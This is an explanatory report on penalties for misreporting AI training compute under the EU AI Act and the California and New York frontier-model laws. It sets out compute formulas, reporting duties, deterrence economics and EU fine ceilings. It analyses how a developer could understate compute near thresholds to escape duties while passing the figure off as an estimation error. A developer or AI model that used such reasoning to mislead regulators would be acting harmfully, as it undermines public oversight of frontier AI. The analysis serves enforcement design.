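# Penalties and Enforcement Incentives Against Misreporting Training Compute

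## What developers must report about training compute, and what counts as misreporting

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computer chips perform to train an artificial intelligence model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that put extra duties on developers whose models exceed a stated amount of training compute, known as a compute threshold. Regulators cannot determine that amount by examining the finished model, so they depend largely on the developer's own figure. A developer that gives a wrong figure, or none, may escape duties that should apply to it, and the penalties for misreporting are meant to deter this. How the penalties work depends first on what a developer must report and to whom.

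Lawmakers chose a count of operations because of how training works. A model's parameters are the many numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and training adjusts them by repeatedly running examples through the model. Adding parameters or examples tends to make a model more capable, and both add operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as the measure's advantage, since it combines model size and data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's in-house research centre, adds that developers can know the number before release and that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out chips, could in principle check it without seeing trade secrets. The study also notes that the number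 rises with spending, so the duties fall on the developers with the most money.

Training compute is still only a loose proxy for capability. Better algorithms keep increasing the capability developers can get from the same compute, and Erben and colleagues find that the link has weakened further as developers put more effort into reasoning at the time of use and into data generated by other models. This shift also makes total training compute harder to define, so developers have more room to disagree honestly about what to include, and can more easily pass off misreporting as honest disagreement.

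### The two formulas

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute and lets developers choose. One starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak theoretical speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reached. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours, so N · L is 200,000 × 3,600 seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the result is about 10^23 FLOP.

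The other formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is a rule of thumb. Training on each token takes about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and about four more in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. The approximation suits large "dense" language models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, it gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

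Some inputs are easier for an outsider to check than others. Chip makers publish H, and a cloud company that rents out the chips will have a good idea of N and L. U and D are usually in the developer's own logs. C is proportional to U, so a utilisation figure that is a quarter too low makes C a quarter too low.

### Who must tell whom what

The EU's AI Act has the most explicit reporting duty. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Large language models are the typical example. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs to its most heavily regulated class, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. One chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40% utilisation, would need about 800 years to perform that much computation. The provider of a model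 in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the company is based.

Authorities learn about training compute by three routes, of which notification is the main one. Article 52(1), reprinted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, gives the provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The two weeks can therefore begin before training does. Developers allocate chips well in advance, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run, the long first stage that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP,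 the provider must notify the Commission. Otherwise, it must keep tracking compute for as long as the model is in development or use, because later fine-tuning (further training that adapts or improves the model) can raise the total above the threshold. The notification states the compute in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider arrived at it.

Providers must also record compute in their technical documentation, which they keep up to date and give on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. Annex XI of the Act lists the computational resources used in training among the required contents. This duty also covers general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP, so a written figure should exist even where no notification is due. Some open-source models are exempt unless they are in the systemic-risk class, so an open-source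 developer that understates its compute may also appear exempt from keeping this documentation.

The remaining route is a request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers under Article 91. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reads them as a sign that the Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the systemic-risk criteria. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also reach models that a company never releases to the public.

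The California and New York laws both apply to a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) toward the total. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model it intends to use that much compute on. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

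Neither statute requires developers to report a compute figure. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a frontier developer that releases a model to publish a transparency report. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and publish a general framework for managing such risks. Each developer calculates its own training compute and compares it with the 10^26 threshold to decide whether the law applies to it.

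New York's law, set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies the Californian list almost word for word but lets a regulator require more information. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must include the developer's corporate identity, addresses, owners and contacts, along with "all the information required by the office". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the office can also consider further reporting requirements when it writes its rules. The office could therefore ask for a compute figure without a new statute, though only from companies that have already classified themselves as large frontier developers.

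### Whether the thresholds still stand

All three numbers still apply in December 2026. The European Union amended the AI Act this year through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but that regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, so the 10^25 presumption and the two-week deadline remain as they were. It postponed other parts of the Act, but the duties for general-purpose models kept their timetable, as the National Law Review noted. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

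The European threshold is the one most likely to change, because the Commission can change it through secondary legislation (a delegated act) without amending the AI Act itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. There is no sign that it has adopted an update since.

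California's 10^26 threshold has been in force since January 2026. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to revise the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, which the present definition does not let them do. The recommendations go to the legislature and do not change the law by themselves. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can breach it yet.

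### Five kinds of conduct

Misreporting means giving a regulator a false, incomplete or misleading account of training compute, or failing to give a required one. Underreporting is misreporting that errs downwards: the stated figure is below the true one, or the developer does not declare a model that is above a threshold. Five kinds of conduct can look alike from outside:

- A false figure. The developer states a number that it knows to be wrong.
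- An incomplete account. What the developer states may be accurate as far as it goes, but it leaves out compute that the rules require it to count.
- Silence. The model is above the threshold and the developer files nothing.
- An honest estimation error. The developer believes its figure and reached it by a reasonable, documented method, and the figure is wrong.
- A lawful choice to train with less compute. The developer changes the training run, and its account of the run is true.

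Only the lawful choice falls outside misreporting. An honest error still counts, because it gives the regulator a wrong number or keeps a required notification from arriving, but the developer is not at fault, which bears on whether a penalty should follow.

Suppose a company trains a model for the EU market on 5,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The chips run for 6 million seconds, about 69 days, at 40% utilisation. The hardware formula gives 5,000 × 6,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The model has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens over all stages, so the other formula gives the same total, 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training accounts for 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tuning for the remaining 0.3 × 10^25. The company must notify the Commission because the two stages together exceed the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

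(a) The company knows the total and states 0.9 × 10^25. The false figure will appear in the technical documentation or in the answer to a request for information, not in a notification, because a company that claims to be below the threshold has nothing to notify. The company has both recorded or supplied a false number and missed the two-week deadline.

(b) The company leaves out the fine-tuning runs and again arrives at 0.9 × 10^25. If it labels the number "pre-training compute", the statement is true but incomplete, because the Act's test is cumulative and includes fine-tuning. If it presents the number as the total, knowing that it isn't, the case is the same as (a). If it sincerely misread the rules on which compute to count, the case is closer to honest error, at least if the misreading was reasonable.

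(c) The company files nothing, even though its internal records may be accurate. If the Commission finds out, it can designate the model on its own initiative, and the company's duties then date from the moment the model met the condition, not from the designation. In practice, those duties go unenforced until somebody notices.

(d) The company unknowingly used a utilisation of 30% when the true value was 40%, so the formula again returns 0.9 × 10^25. This is an honest estimation error if the method was reasonable, which is in some doubt because the parameter formula would have returned 1.2 × 10^25 and exposed the gap. The Commission tolerates a 30% margin in estimates, and the true value here is a third above the stated one. The notification is late regardless, because the two weeks run from the moment the model meets the condition, and Article 52(1) contains no exception for a provider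 that was unaware of it. Once the company discovers the mistake, it can no longer plead ignorance, and if it keeps quiet, it is in the same position as the company in (c).

A developer can report the same 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP because it lied, left something out or made a mistake, and an investigator can't determine which from the figure alone. The calculations behind the figure might reveal the cause, which is one reason it is useful for providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, as the Commission expects.

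Suppose instead that the company stops at 7.5 trillion tokens and skips the rest. The true total is 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 7.5 × 10^12 = 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so no notification is due. Even if the company stopped purely to stay out of the systemic-risk class, an accurate account of its compute would not be misreporting. But it must keep counting, and a later round of fine-tuning using 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP would make notification due again.

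A provider that does notify can also benefit from a false figure. The Act lets it argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class despite passing 10^25. The European Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold when judging this argument, so a company with a true total of 5 × 10^25 has a reason to report 1.2 × 10^25. If the Commission accepts the argument and later learns that the information behind it was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading, it can reverse the decision.

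The 1.2 × 10^25 model is at about an eighth of California's threshold, so the state's law does not apply. If every compute figure in the example were ten times larger, the law would apply, but the cases would be hard to tell apart because California does not require developers to file a compute figure, so none would file a false 0.9 × 10^26. Whether the developer lied to itself, forgot to count the fine-tuning, ignored the law or misjudged its utilisation, the public would see only a model without the required transparency report. New York will be in the same position from January unless its new office decides to ask for the figure.

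## How the expected penalty is calculated

Whether a developer misreports may depend on what it expects to gain and lose. Economists describe the choice with three quantities: the monetary gain from misreporting (g), the penalty (F), and the probability that the developer ends up paying it (p). The expected penalty is p multiplied by F.

The standard theory comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), which treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person offends if the offence offers more expected utility, the economist's measure of how much someone values an outcome, than the other ways they could use their time and resources. With F as the penalty, the expected utility of an offence is

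EU = p · U(Y − F) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

Y is what the offence brings in and U converts money into utility. Suppose the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it values a gamble at its average payoff and regards a 10% chance of losing $100 million as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. The expression then reduces to Y − pF. If honest reporting would have brought in Y₀, the gain from misreporting is g = Y − Y₀, and the company misreports when

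g > p · F

Dividing both sides by F gives the break-even probability:

p* = g / F

Misreporting is profitable on average only if the probability of being fined is below p*. If a company would save $10 million by misreporting and the fine is $100 million, p* is 10%. If the true probability is 5%, the expected penalty is $5 million and the company gains $5 million on average. At 20%, the expected penalty is $20 million and the company loses $10 million on average. If the fine were only $8 million, p* would be 125%, so the company would profit from misreporting even if the regulator caught every lie.

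The probability p covers both detection and punishment, because a regulator may discover a false figure and still fail to secure a penalty. Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* raises this complication about tax cases. If the regulator has a 25% chance of noticing the false figure and a 40% chance of then imposing a fine, p is 10%. F is the fine the company expects to pay, which may be far below the legal maximum. If the maximum is $100 million but fines average $30 million, p* in the example rises from 10% to 33%.

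The company may also lose its gain when the regulator catches it, because it then has to do the work it skipped. If so, it keeps g only if it escapes detection, so it misreports when (1 − p)g > pF, and the break-even probability p* becomes g / (g + F). This lowers p* only slightly with a $100 million fine, from 10% to 9.1%, but with the $8 million fine p* falls from an impossible 125% to 56%.

Risk neutrality is a simplification, but a reasonable one for some developers. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) applies a risk-neutral model of tax evasion to large firms with several businesses, whose decisions are little affected by a bad result in one of them. This model fits a technology conglomerate better than a company that sells only AI models and might not survive a very large fine.

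For a risk-neutral company, doubling p and doubling F have the same effect. Becker shows that, in this framework, offenders who dislike risk respond more to the severity of punishment than to its certainty. Many judges have thought that certainty deters more, but that can be true only if offenders enjoy risk. The early studies he cites, on seven kinds of felony in the United States, mostly found a larger effect from certainty, but evidence on crimes such as burglary and car theft is a poor guide to how companies respond to penalties.

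### Why very high fines with rare checks fall short

Raising either p or F strengthens deterrence, but raising p means paying more investigators, whereas a fine only moves money from the offender to the state. Becker concludes that, with risk-neutral offenders, society's losses are smallest when p is close to zero and F is high enough to keep pF at the desired level. A 10% chance of a $100 million fine and a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine both give an expected penalty of $10 million, but the second requires about a tenth as many inspections.

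Regulators of training compute can take this approach only so far, first because legislatures cap fines. Once F reaches its cap, only a higher p can deter a company with more to gain. In the example, if the cap is $100 million and the gain rises to $40 million, the regulator has to penalise at least 40% of violators.

A company's assets also limit the penalty. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, note that the largest feasible penalty may be the offender's wealth. A developer with $200 million can lose at most $200 million, so a 1% chance of a $1 billion fine gives it an expected penalty of $2 million instead of the intended $10 million. Frequent checks with moderate fines would deter this developer more effectively than rare checks with enormous fines.

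Proportionality also matters because p can fall as F rises. Becker mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. If a legislature raises a fine tenfold but courts find it excessive for a missed filing and uphold it half as often, the expected penalty rises only fivefold. EU law also requires fines to be proportionate, so a company has grounds to challenge one that is out of scale with its offence.

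Then there are honest mistakes. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to investigators who make errors. Let q₁ be the probability that an investigation wrongly finds an honest company guilty and q₀ the probability that it wrongly clears a guilty one. A guilty company's expected penalty is p(1 − q₀)F and an honest company's is p·q₁·F. What deters is the difference between them, so a company misreports when

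g > p · F · (1 − q₀ − q₁)

Both kinds of error weaken deterrence, because a company that lies may escape the fine and an honest one may have to pay it anyway. If the probability of an investigation (p) is 10%, the fine (F) is $100 million, and an investigation has a 20% chance of missing a lie (q₀) and a 10% chance of penalizing an honest company (q₁), then lying raises a company's expected penalty by $7 million, compared with $10 million if investigations made no errors. Each honest company faces an expected penalty of $1 million. A 1% chance of investigation with a $1 billion fine would leave that average unchanged, but an honest company wrongly found to have lied would pay the full $1 billion. Such mistakes seem especially likely with training compute, because a bad estimate can produce the same figure as a lie.

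Raising the fine F while lowering its probability p can also leave society worse off when people are risk-averse, as A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell explain in *law, public enforcement of* (The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, 2008). Risk-averse people fear a small chance of a huge fine more than a certain fine of the same expected amount, so the enforcer can maintain deterrence with a smaller pF, but it then collects less in fines. The lost revenue reflects the burden of the extra risk, and it can exceed what the enforcer saves on investigations. This matters little for a conglomerate that is indifferent to risk and more for a start-up, including an honest one that fears a mistaken finding.

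If every false figure carries the same very high fine, a company that has already decided to lie has no reason to keep the lie small. Economists call the incentive to stop at the lesser offence *marginal deterrence*, a term that Kaplow and Shavell trace to George Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted 1974). This incentive depends on the difference between the expected penalties for the lesser and the greater offence.

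Suppose a company whose true total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP is arguing that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class. Stating 4 × 10^25 would be worth $12 million to it, and stating 1.2 × 10^25 would be worth $18 million. With a flat fine of $100 million and a 10% chance of paying it, the small lie has an expected net gain of $2 million and the large one $8 million, so the company tells the large one. Cutting the fine for the small lie to $30 million raises that lie's expected net gain to $9 million, and the company switches to it. But the lower fine also makes small lies more attractive to other companies, since any gain above $3 million now makes one worthwhile. The regulator can avoid this if it is better at catching large lies. With both fines at $100 million, a 20% chance of penalising the large lie would turn its expected gain of $8 million into an expected loss of $2 million.

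The same reasoning leads to a graduated scale of fines. In Kaplow and Shavell's version with several offences and no self-reporting, the best fine for each offence equals the harm it does divided by the probability of an investigation. Fines therefore rise with harm until they reach the maximum. Beyond that point, the formula gives a fine larger than the offender can pay, so the most harmful offences are underdeterred.

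### How much to hide

Becker's condition covers whether to break a rule. A company filling in a form can also choose how far to depart from the truth. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled that choice for income tax in 1972, and Sandmo later restated the model. A taxpayer has true income W, pays tax at rate t and hides an amount e. If the tax authority finds the hidden income, it charges a penalty rate θ on it in place of t, with θ higher than t. The taxpayer is left with one of two incomes:

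Undetected: Y = (1 − t)W + te

Detected: Z = (1 − t)W − (θ − t)e

The taxpayer chooses e to make (1 − p)U(Y) + pU(Z) as large as possible. At the best choice, hiding one more dollar adds as much expected utility if it goes undetected as it costs if it is found:

(1 − p) · t · U′(Y) = p · (θ − t) · U′(Z)

U′ is the value of one extra dollar at a given income. When the taxpayer hides nothing, Y and Z are equal and U′ cancels out. Hiding the first dollar is therefore worthwhile exactly when (1 − p)t > p(θ − t), which simplifies to

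t > p · θ

This is the same test as g > pF, applied to a single dollar. The taxpayer's dislike of risk affects how much they hide, but not whether they hide anything. For example, with an income of 100, a tax rate of 20% and a penalty rate of 40%, p* is one half. If utility is the logarithm of income, a common way to represent moderate dislike of risk, the best amount to hide is 400 × (1 − 2p), up to the full 100. At a detection probability of 50% the taxpayer hides nothing, at 45% they hide 40, at 40% they hide 80, and below 37.5% they hide everything. A risk-neutral taxpayer would switch from hiding nothing to hiding everything as soon as p fell below one half.

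Higher penalties and more frequent detection both reduce the amount hidden. A higher tax rate could raise or lower it in this model, because hiding a dollar saves more tax, but the taxpayer is also poorer and so, on Sandmo's assumptions, less willing to take the risk.

The tax model only partly applies to training compute. A taxpayer saves a little more with each extra dollar of hidden income, whereas a developer hiding compute benefits only once its reported total falls below the threshold. A developer with a true total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP escapes the European duties, which apply above 10^25, by hiding slightly more than 0.2 × 10^25, and gains nothing further by hiding the rest. Dishonest figures are therefore likely to be just below the threshold, where they are also easiest to defend as estimation errors. A developer at 5 × 10^25 would have to hide four-fifths of its compute to get the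 same benefit, which is harder to explain. A provider that has already given notice of crossing the threshold, but wants to appear only slightly above it, does gain gradually from hiding more compute, as in the tax model.

### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell ask what happens when offenders can turn themselves in. Let r be the penalty for a company that reports its own violation before any investigation. A company that stays silent faces the usual expected penalty, so a violator comes forward when

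r ≤ p · F

The penalty for confessing, r, can be set equal to pF, the chance of paying the full fine multiplied by the size of that fine. With a fine of $100 million and a 10% chance of paying it, r would be $10 million. A company thinking about breaking the rule then faces an average penalty of $10 million whether it plans to confess or to hide, so the rule deters the same companies as it would without the option to confess. But the regulator no longer has to look for the companies that confess.

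Suppose that 100 companies could break the rule and that 20 of them would gain more than $10 million from doing so. Without self-reporting, the regulator investigates 10% of the companies, and on average catches two of the 20 violators and collects $200 million. With self-reporting, the 20 violators come forward and pay $10 million each, and the regulator investigates 10% of the other 80 companies. It collects the same amount with eight investigations instead of ten, and learns about all 20 violations instead of two. Processing the reports costs money, which reduces the saving. For AI rules, the extra information may be worth more than the saved investigations, since notification is meant to tell the regulator which models exist.

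The discount for confessing can be too large or too small. A company breaks the rule when its gain exceeds the smaller of the reduced fine, r, and the expected penalty for concealment, pF, where p is the chance of detection and F is the full fine. If r were only $2 million, every company with more than $2 million to gain would break the rule and then confess. If the discount is too small, companies that have broken the rule have little reason to come forward. For example, a developer might discover, months after release, that it used the wrong utilisation figure and should have notified the regulator. If it would pay the same fine for late notification as for concealment, r equals F, and coming forward makes financial sense only if detection is certain. The discount also depends on the regulator making some checks. When p is close to zero, r has to be close to zero as well for confessing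 to make financial sense, and nothing deters the original violation.

Kaplow and Shavell also work out whom to check when companies can report violations of different sizes. Under the best scheme, the regulator most often investigates companies that report no violation, and imposes the maximum penalty only on those that lie. For training compute, this would mean concentrating checks on developers that say they are below a threshold. But such developers usually file nothing, so the regulator has no list of them.

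### Whether companies decide this way

People do not follow the simplest version of the theory. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2007) calculate in *Why do people pay taxes* that each pound of evaded tax brings an expected return of 91 to 98.5 pence at the audit rates and penalties seen in practice. Under the standard model, everyone should therefore hide some income, but only about 30% of taxpayers do. Managers deciding whether to misreport training compute might likewise pass up a profitable gamble or misjudge the odds.

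Becker anticipated part of this objection and denied that the theory needs perfect knowledge or rapid calculation. Sandmo replies more specifically that people respond to the probability they believe they face, which surveys suggest taxpayers may put well above the true audit rate. Many also have little opportunity to cheat, because employers report wages directly to the tax authority and a false figure would almost certainly be discovered. He adds that rival theories of how people handle risk change the prediction of who evades, but still predict much the same effects of higher p and θ on those who do. The direction of the theory's predictions is therefore more reliable than the exact value of p*. Hiding the size of a training run is also a rarer and costlier decision than how to fill in a tax return, and lawyers and finance staff are likely to review it, which probably brings it closer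 to the calculation in the model.

A more serious problem is that the person who decides whether to misreport may not pay the company's fine. Suppose an executive will receive a $2 million bonus if a model launches on time, but would lose a job worth $5 million if the regulator exposed a false compute figure. The executive's break-even probability of exposure is 40%, while the company's is 10%. If the true probability is 20%, the executive gains by lying even though the company would be better off reporting honestly. Individuals can also have less incentive to lie than the company does, since an engineer who gains nothing from the lie has no reason to risk a career for it.

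The same test can be applied to the individual, using that person's g and F. Shareholders can narrow the gap between the individual's incentives and the company's by taking back bonuses after a violation, and founders who own much of a company already bear a large part of its fine. Legislators can add personal penalties. Kaplow and Shavell find that even threatening prison for those who fail to report can place little burden on society, because in their model, when investigations are accurate, every violator reports and nobody goes to prison. If investigators make mistakes, the only people who would go to prison in that model are innocent, which is a strong reason not to threaten prison for estimation errors.

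Some companies will report honestly whatever the odds, out of habit, conviction or concern for their reputation. Sandmo builds two such motives into the tax model: the stigma of exposure, which a person suffers only if caught, and a bad conscience, which comes with the lie itself. In money terms, with R as the reputational loss and m as the cost of a bad conscience, the company misreports when

g > p · (F + R) + m

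If exposure would cost the company in the first example $50 million in lost customers, p* falls from 10% to 10/150, or 6.7%. If it would also take $4 million to overcome its staff's reluctance to lie, p* falls further, to 6/150, or 4%. These motives can deter lying when the probability of detection is too low for the fine alone to do so, but they vary between companies, and a regulator cannot count on them in the company most tempted to lie. The reputational loss, R, also depends on publicity. If the regulator settles the case confidentially, customers never hear of it and R is close to zero.

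## European Union fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

In the European Union, a developer that misreports training compute risks a fine under Article 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 101*, an online copy of the text as amended in July 2026, gives a single ceiling of 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. This ceiling is the largest possible value of F. The Commission has not yet fined anyone under the article, so it is harder to say what a provider would actually pay. The closest record of real fines comes from merger control, where the Commission also relies on information that companies provide.

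### The four grounds

The Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently did any of the following:

- (a) infringed the relevant provisions of the Act;
- (b) failed to comply with a request for information under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- (c) failed to carry out a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93, such as withdrawing a model;
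- (d) failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

If the company in the earlier example, which trained a model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, files nothing, it breaches the duty to notify, which falls under ground (a). The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that it may fine a provider for this. If the AI Office then asks for the total training compute and the company answers 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, it has supplied incorrect information under ground (b). Ignoring an order to carry out a risk assessment would add ground (c), and refusing to let evaluators examine the model would add ground (d).

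Every ground for a fine requires intention or negligence. A company that knows its total training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but reports 0.9 × 10^25 acts intentionally. One that forgot to count its fine-tuning may have been negligent. If a company took proper care and still got the figure wrong, the Commission cannot fine it, even if its notification was late. The Act doesn't define negligence, and the Commission's 30% tolerance for compute estimates only partly settles which errors are negligent.

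Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, lawyers may answer a request on a company's behalf, but the company remains fully responsible for anything incorrect, incomplete or misleading in the answer.

### The ceiling and the amount

The ceiling's two limits, 3% of turnover and €15 million, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could pay up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

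Article 101, which covers providers of general-purpose models, has no lower ceiling for small companies, unlike Article 99, which governs most other fines under the Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, small and medium-sized companies fined under Article 99 pay at most the percentage of turnover or the fixed amount, whichever is *lower*, and the 2026 amendments extended this to somewhat larger companies for most breaches. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a maximum of €60,000 under that article's 3% tier. If it had used investors' money to train a general-purpose model, its maximum under Article 101 would be €15 million, though proportionality should keep the actual fine far lower.

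The "preceding financial year" also matters for companies that grow quickly. In competition cases, the Commission normally counts back from the year of its decision, not the year of the offence. If it does the same here, a developer whose turnover was €1 billion when it gave the false figure and €10 billion in the year before the decision would face a maximum fine of €300 million instead of €30 million.

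When setting a fine within the ceiling, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate and appropriate. It must also take into account any binding commitments the provider has made to it, and commitments under a code of practice. The main code is voluntary and describes how providers can meet their duties. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission may treat carrying out the code's commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, but a signatory that had lied about its compute would probably deserve little credit for this.

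The factors in Article 101 are less detailed than those in Article 99, also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under Article 99, national authorities setting a fine should consider any financial benefit from the infringement, the offender's cooperation, and whether the offender reported the infringement itself. Article 101 mentions none of these. The Commission could still consider them, because its fines must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a fine smaller than the gain would hardly dissuade anyone. But a provider that discovers an old mistake has no written assurance that reporting it will reduce its fine. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, r is the penalty for those who report themselves. Nobody has set r here, so the provider has to guess whether it is far enough below F to make reporting worthwhile.

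Article 101 also refers in passing to a "periodic penalty payment", a charge that typically grows each day until a company complies, but the sentence that gives the Commission its power to penalise providers mentions only fines. Without a daily charge, the Commission has less leverage over a provider that would rather pay a single fine than hand over its training logs.

A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" under EU law. This means the Court can check whether the Commission followed the law and can also replace the Commission's figure with its own. It may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An appeal therefore carries some risk for the provider, but the prospect of a reduction lowers the F a company expects to pay when it estimates the penalty beforehand.

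### The mistaken 1% ceiling

Article 101 sets the same maximum fine, 3% of turnover or €15 million, for all four grounds. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives this general maximum correctly, but incorrectly states that providers that fail to comply with information requests or deny access for evaluations face at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

The lower figures come from Article 99(5), which covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a company gives to notified bodies or national competent authorities "in reply to a request". Notified bodies are organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before companies sell them, and national competent authorities are the regulators in each member state. The Commission is neither, and only the Commission enforces the duties on providers of general-purpose models. A false compute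 figure sent to the Commission's AI Office therefore falls under Article 101.

The 1% tier could still apply to a model provider that gave a national authority a false compute figure. Providers must show their technical documentation on request to national authorities as well as to the AI Office, and giving a national authority a false figure in response to such a request would fit the wording of Article 99(5). The false figure would also breach the provider's duties under Article 53, for which the Commission could impose a fine of up to 3%.

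For a provider with a turnover of €10 billion that stands to gain €10 million, the mistake raises the break-even probability p* from 3.3% (with the correct maximum fine of €300 million) to 10% (with a maximum of €100 million).

### False figures that nobody requested

The first half of ground (b) concerns requests under Article 91, but it is unclear whether the second half, on supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, also covers information that nobody requested. This matters because the Commission learns about compute mainly through notifications, which providers submit without a request.

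A provider whose true total is 5 × 10^25 FLOP might state 1.2 × 10^25 in its notification to support its argument for an exemption. Would that count as supplying incorrect information under ground (b)?

On a narrow reading, the second half of ground (b) covers only answers to requests, so it does not cover a false figure that a provider volunteers. Article 91 supports this reading because it requires the Commission to warn the provider, in every request, of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that volunteers a figure gets no such warning. Grounds (b), (c) and (d) also correspond to the Commission's powers to request information, request measures and evaluate models, respectively. The European Commission's own summary of Article 101, which has no legal force, refers to providers that do not properly supply *requested* information. The EU's Merger Regulation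 has one ground for false statements in notifications and another for false replies to requests, so legislators had a model to copy if they wanted to cover both.

The wide reading has strong textual support in Article 99(5), which uses almost the same words as ground (b) about incorrect, incomplete or misleading information but adds "in reply to a request", a limit that ground (b) omits. A court may presume that legislators who included the limit in one article and omitted it two articles later did so deliberately. The narrow reading also makes the second half of ground (b) nearly redundant, because a provider that answers a request falsely has arguably already failed to comply with it. The wide reading also fits the Act's purpose better, since false notifications can mislead the Commission as badly as false answers.

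Neither reading is clearly right. Courts tend to read ambiguous penalty provisions narrowly, which favours the provider, so the Commission would be unwise to rely on ground (b) alone in a case about a notification.

Ground (a) covers much of this gap. If the false figure is below 10^25, the provider will normally have filed nothing, and the missed notification is itself an infringement. It is less clear whether ground (a) covers a provider that states 1.2 × 10^25 instead of 5 × 10^25. Article 52(1) requires the notification to include the information needed to demonstrate that the model meets the threshold. The lower figure does demonstrate that, so the provider could argue that it gave everything the Act required. The instruction to state the total to two significant figures comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers. The Commission would reply that false information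 cannot satisfy a duty to inform. That seems the better view, but no court has ruled on it.

The technical documentation, which must also cover compute, is a firmer basis for a fine. A provider that repeats the false 1.2 × 10^25 there breaches Article 53, whatever the status of the notification. If it records the true 5 × 10^25, the AI Office will discover the lie as soon as it requests the documentation.

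Fining the provider for neglecting its systemic-risk duties is harder if the Commission has accepted its argument for an exemption. According to the European Commission, the duties end when the provider is told of the acceptance. If the Commission later discovers the lie and reverses its decision, the model "becomes" a model with systemic risk, which suggests that the duties do not apply retroactively to the exemption period. If so, the provider would have avoided them for months or years, and the Commission would have to fine it for lying instead. The acceptance decision requires the provider to notify again if it becomes known that the decision was based on misleading information, but a provider that lied on purpose is unlikely to do so.

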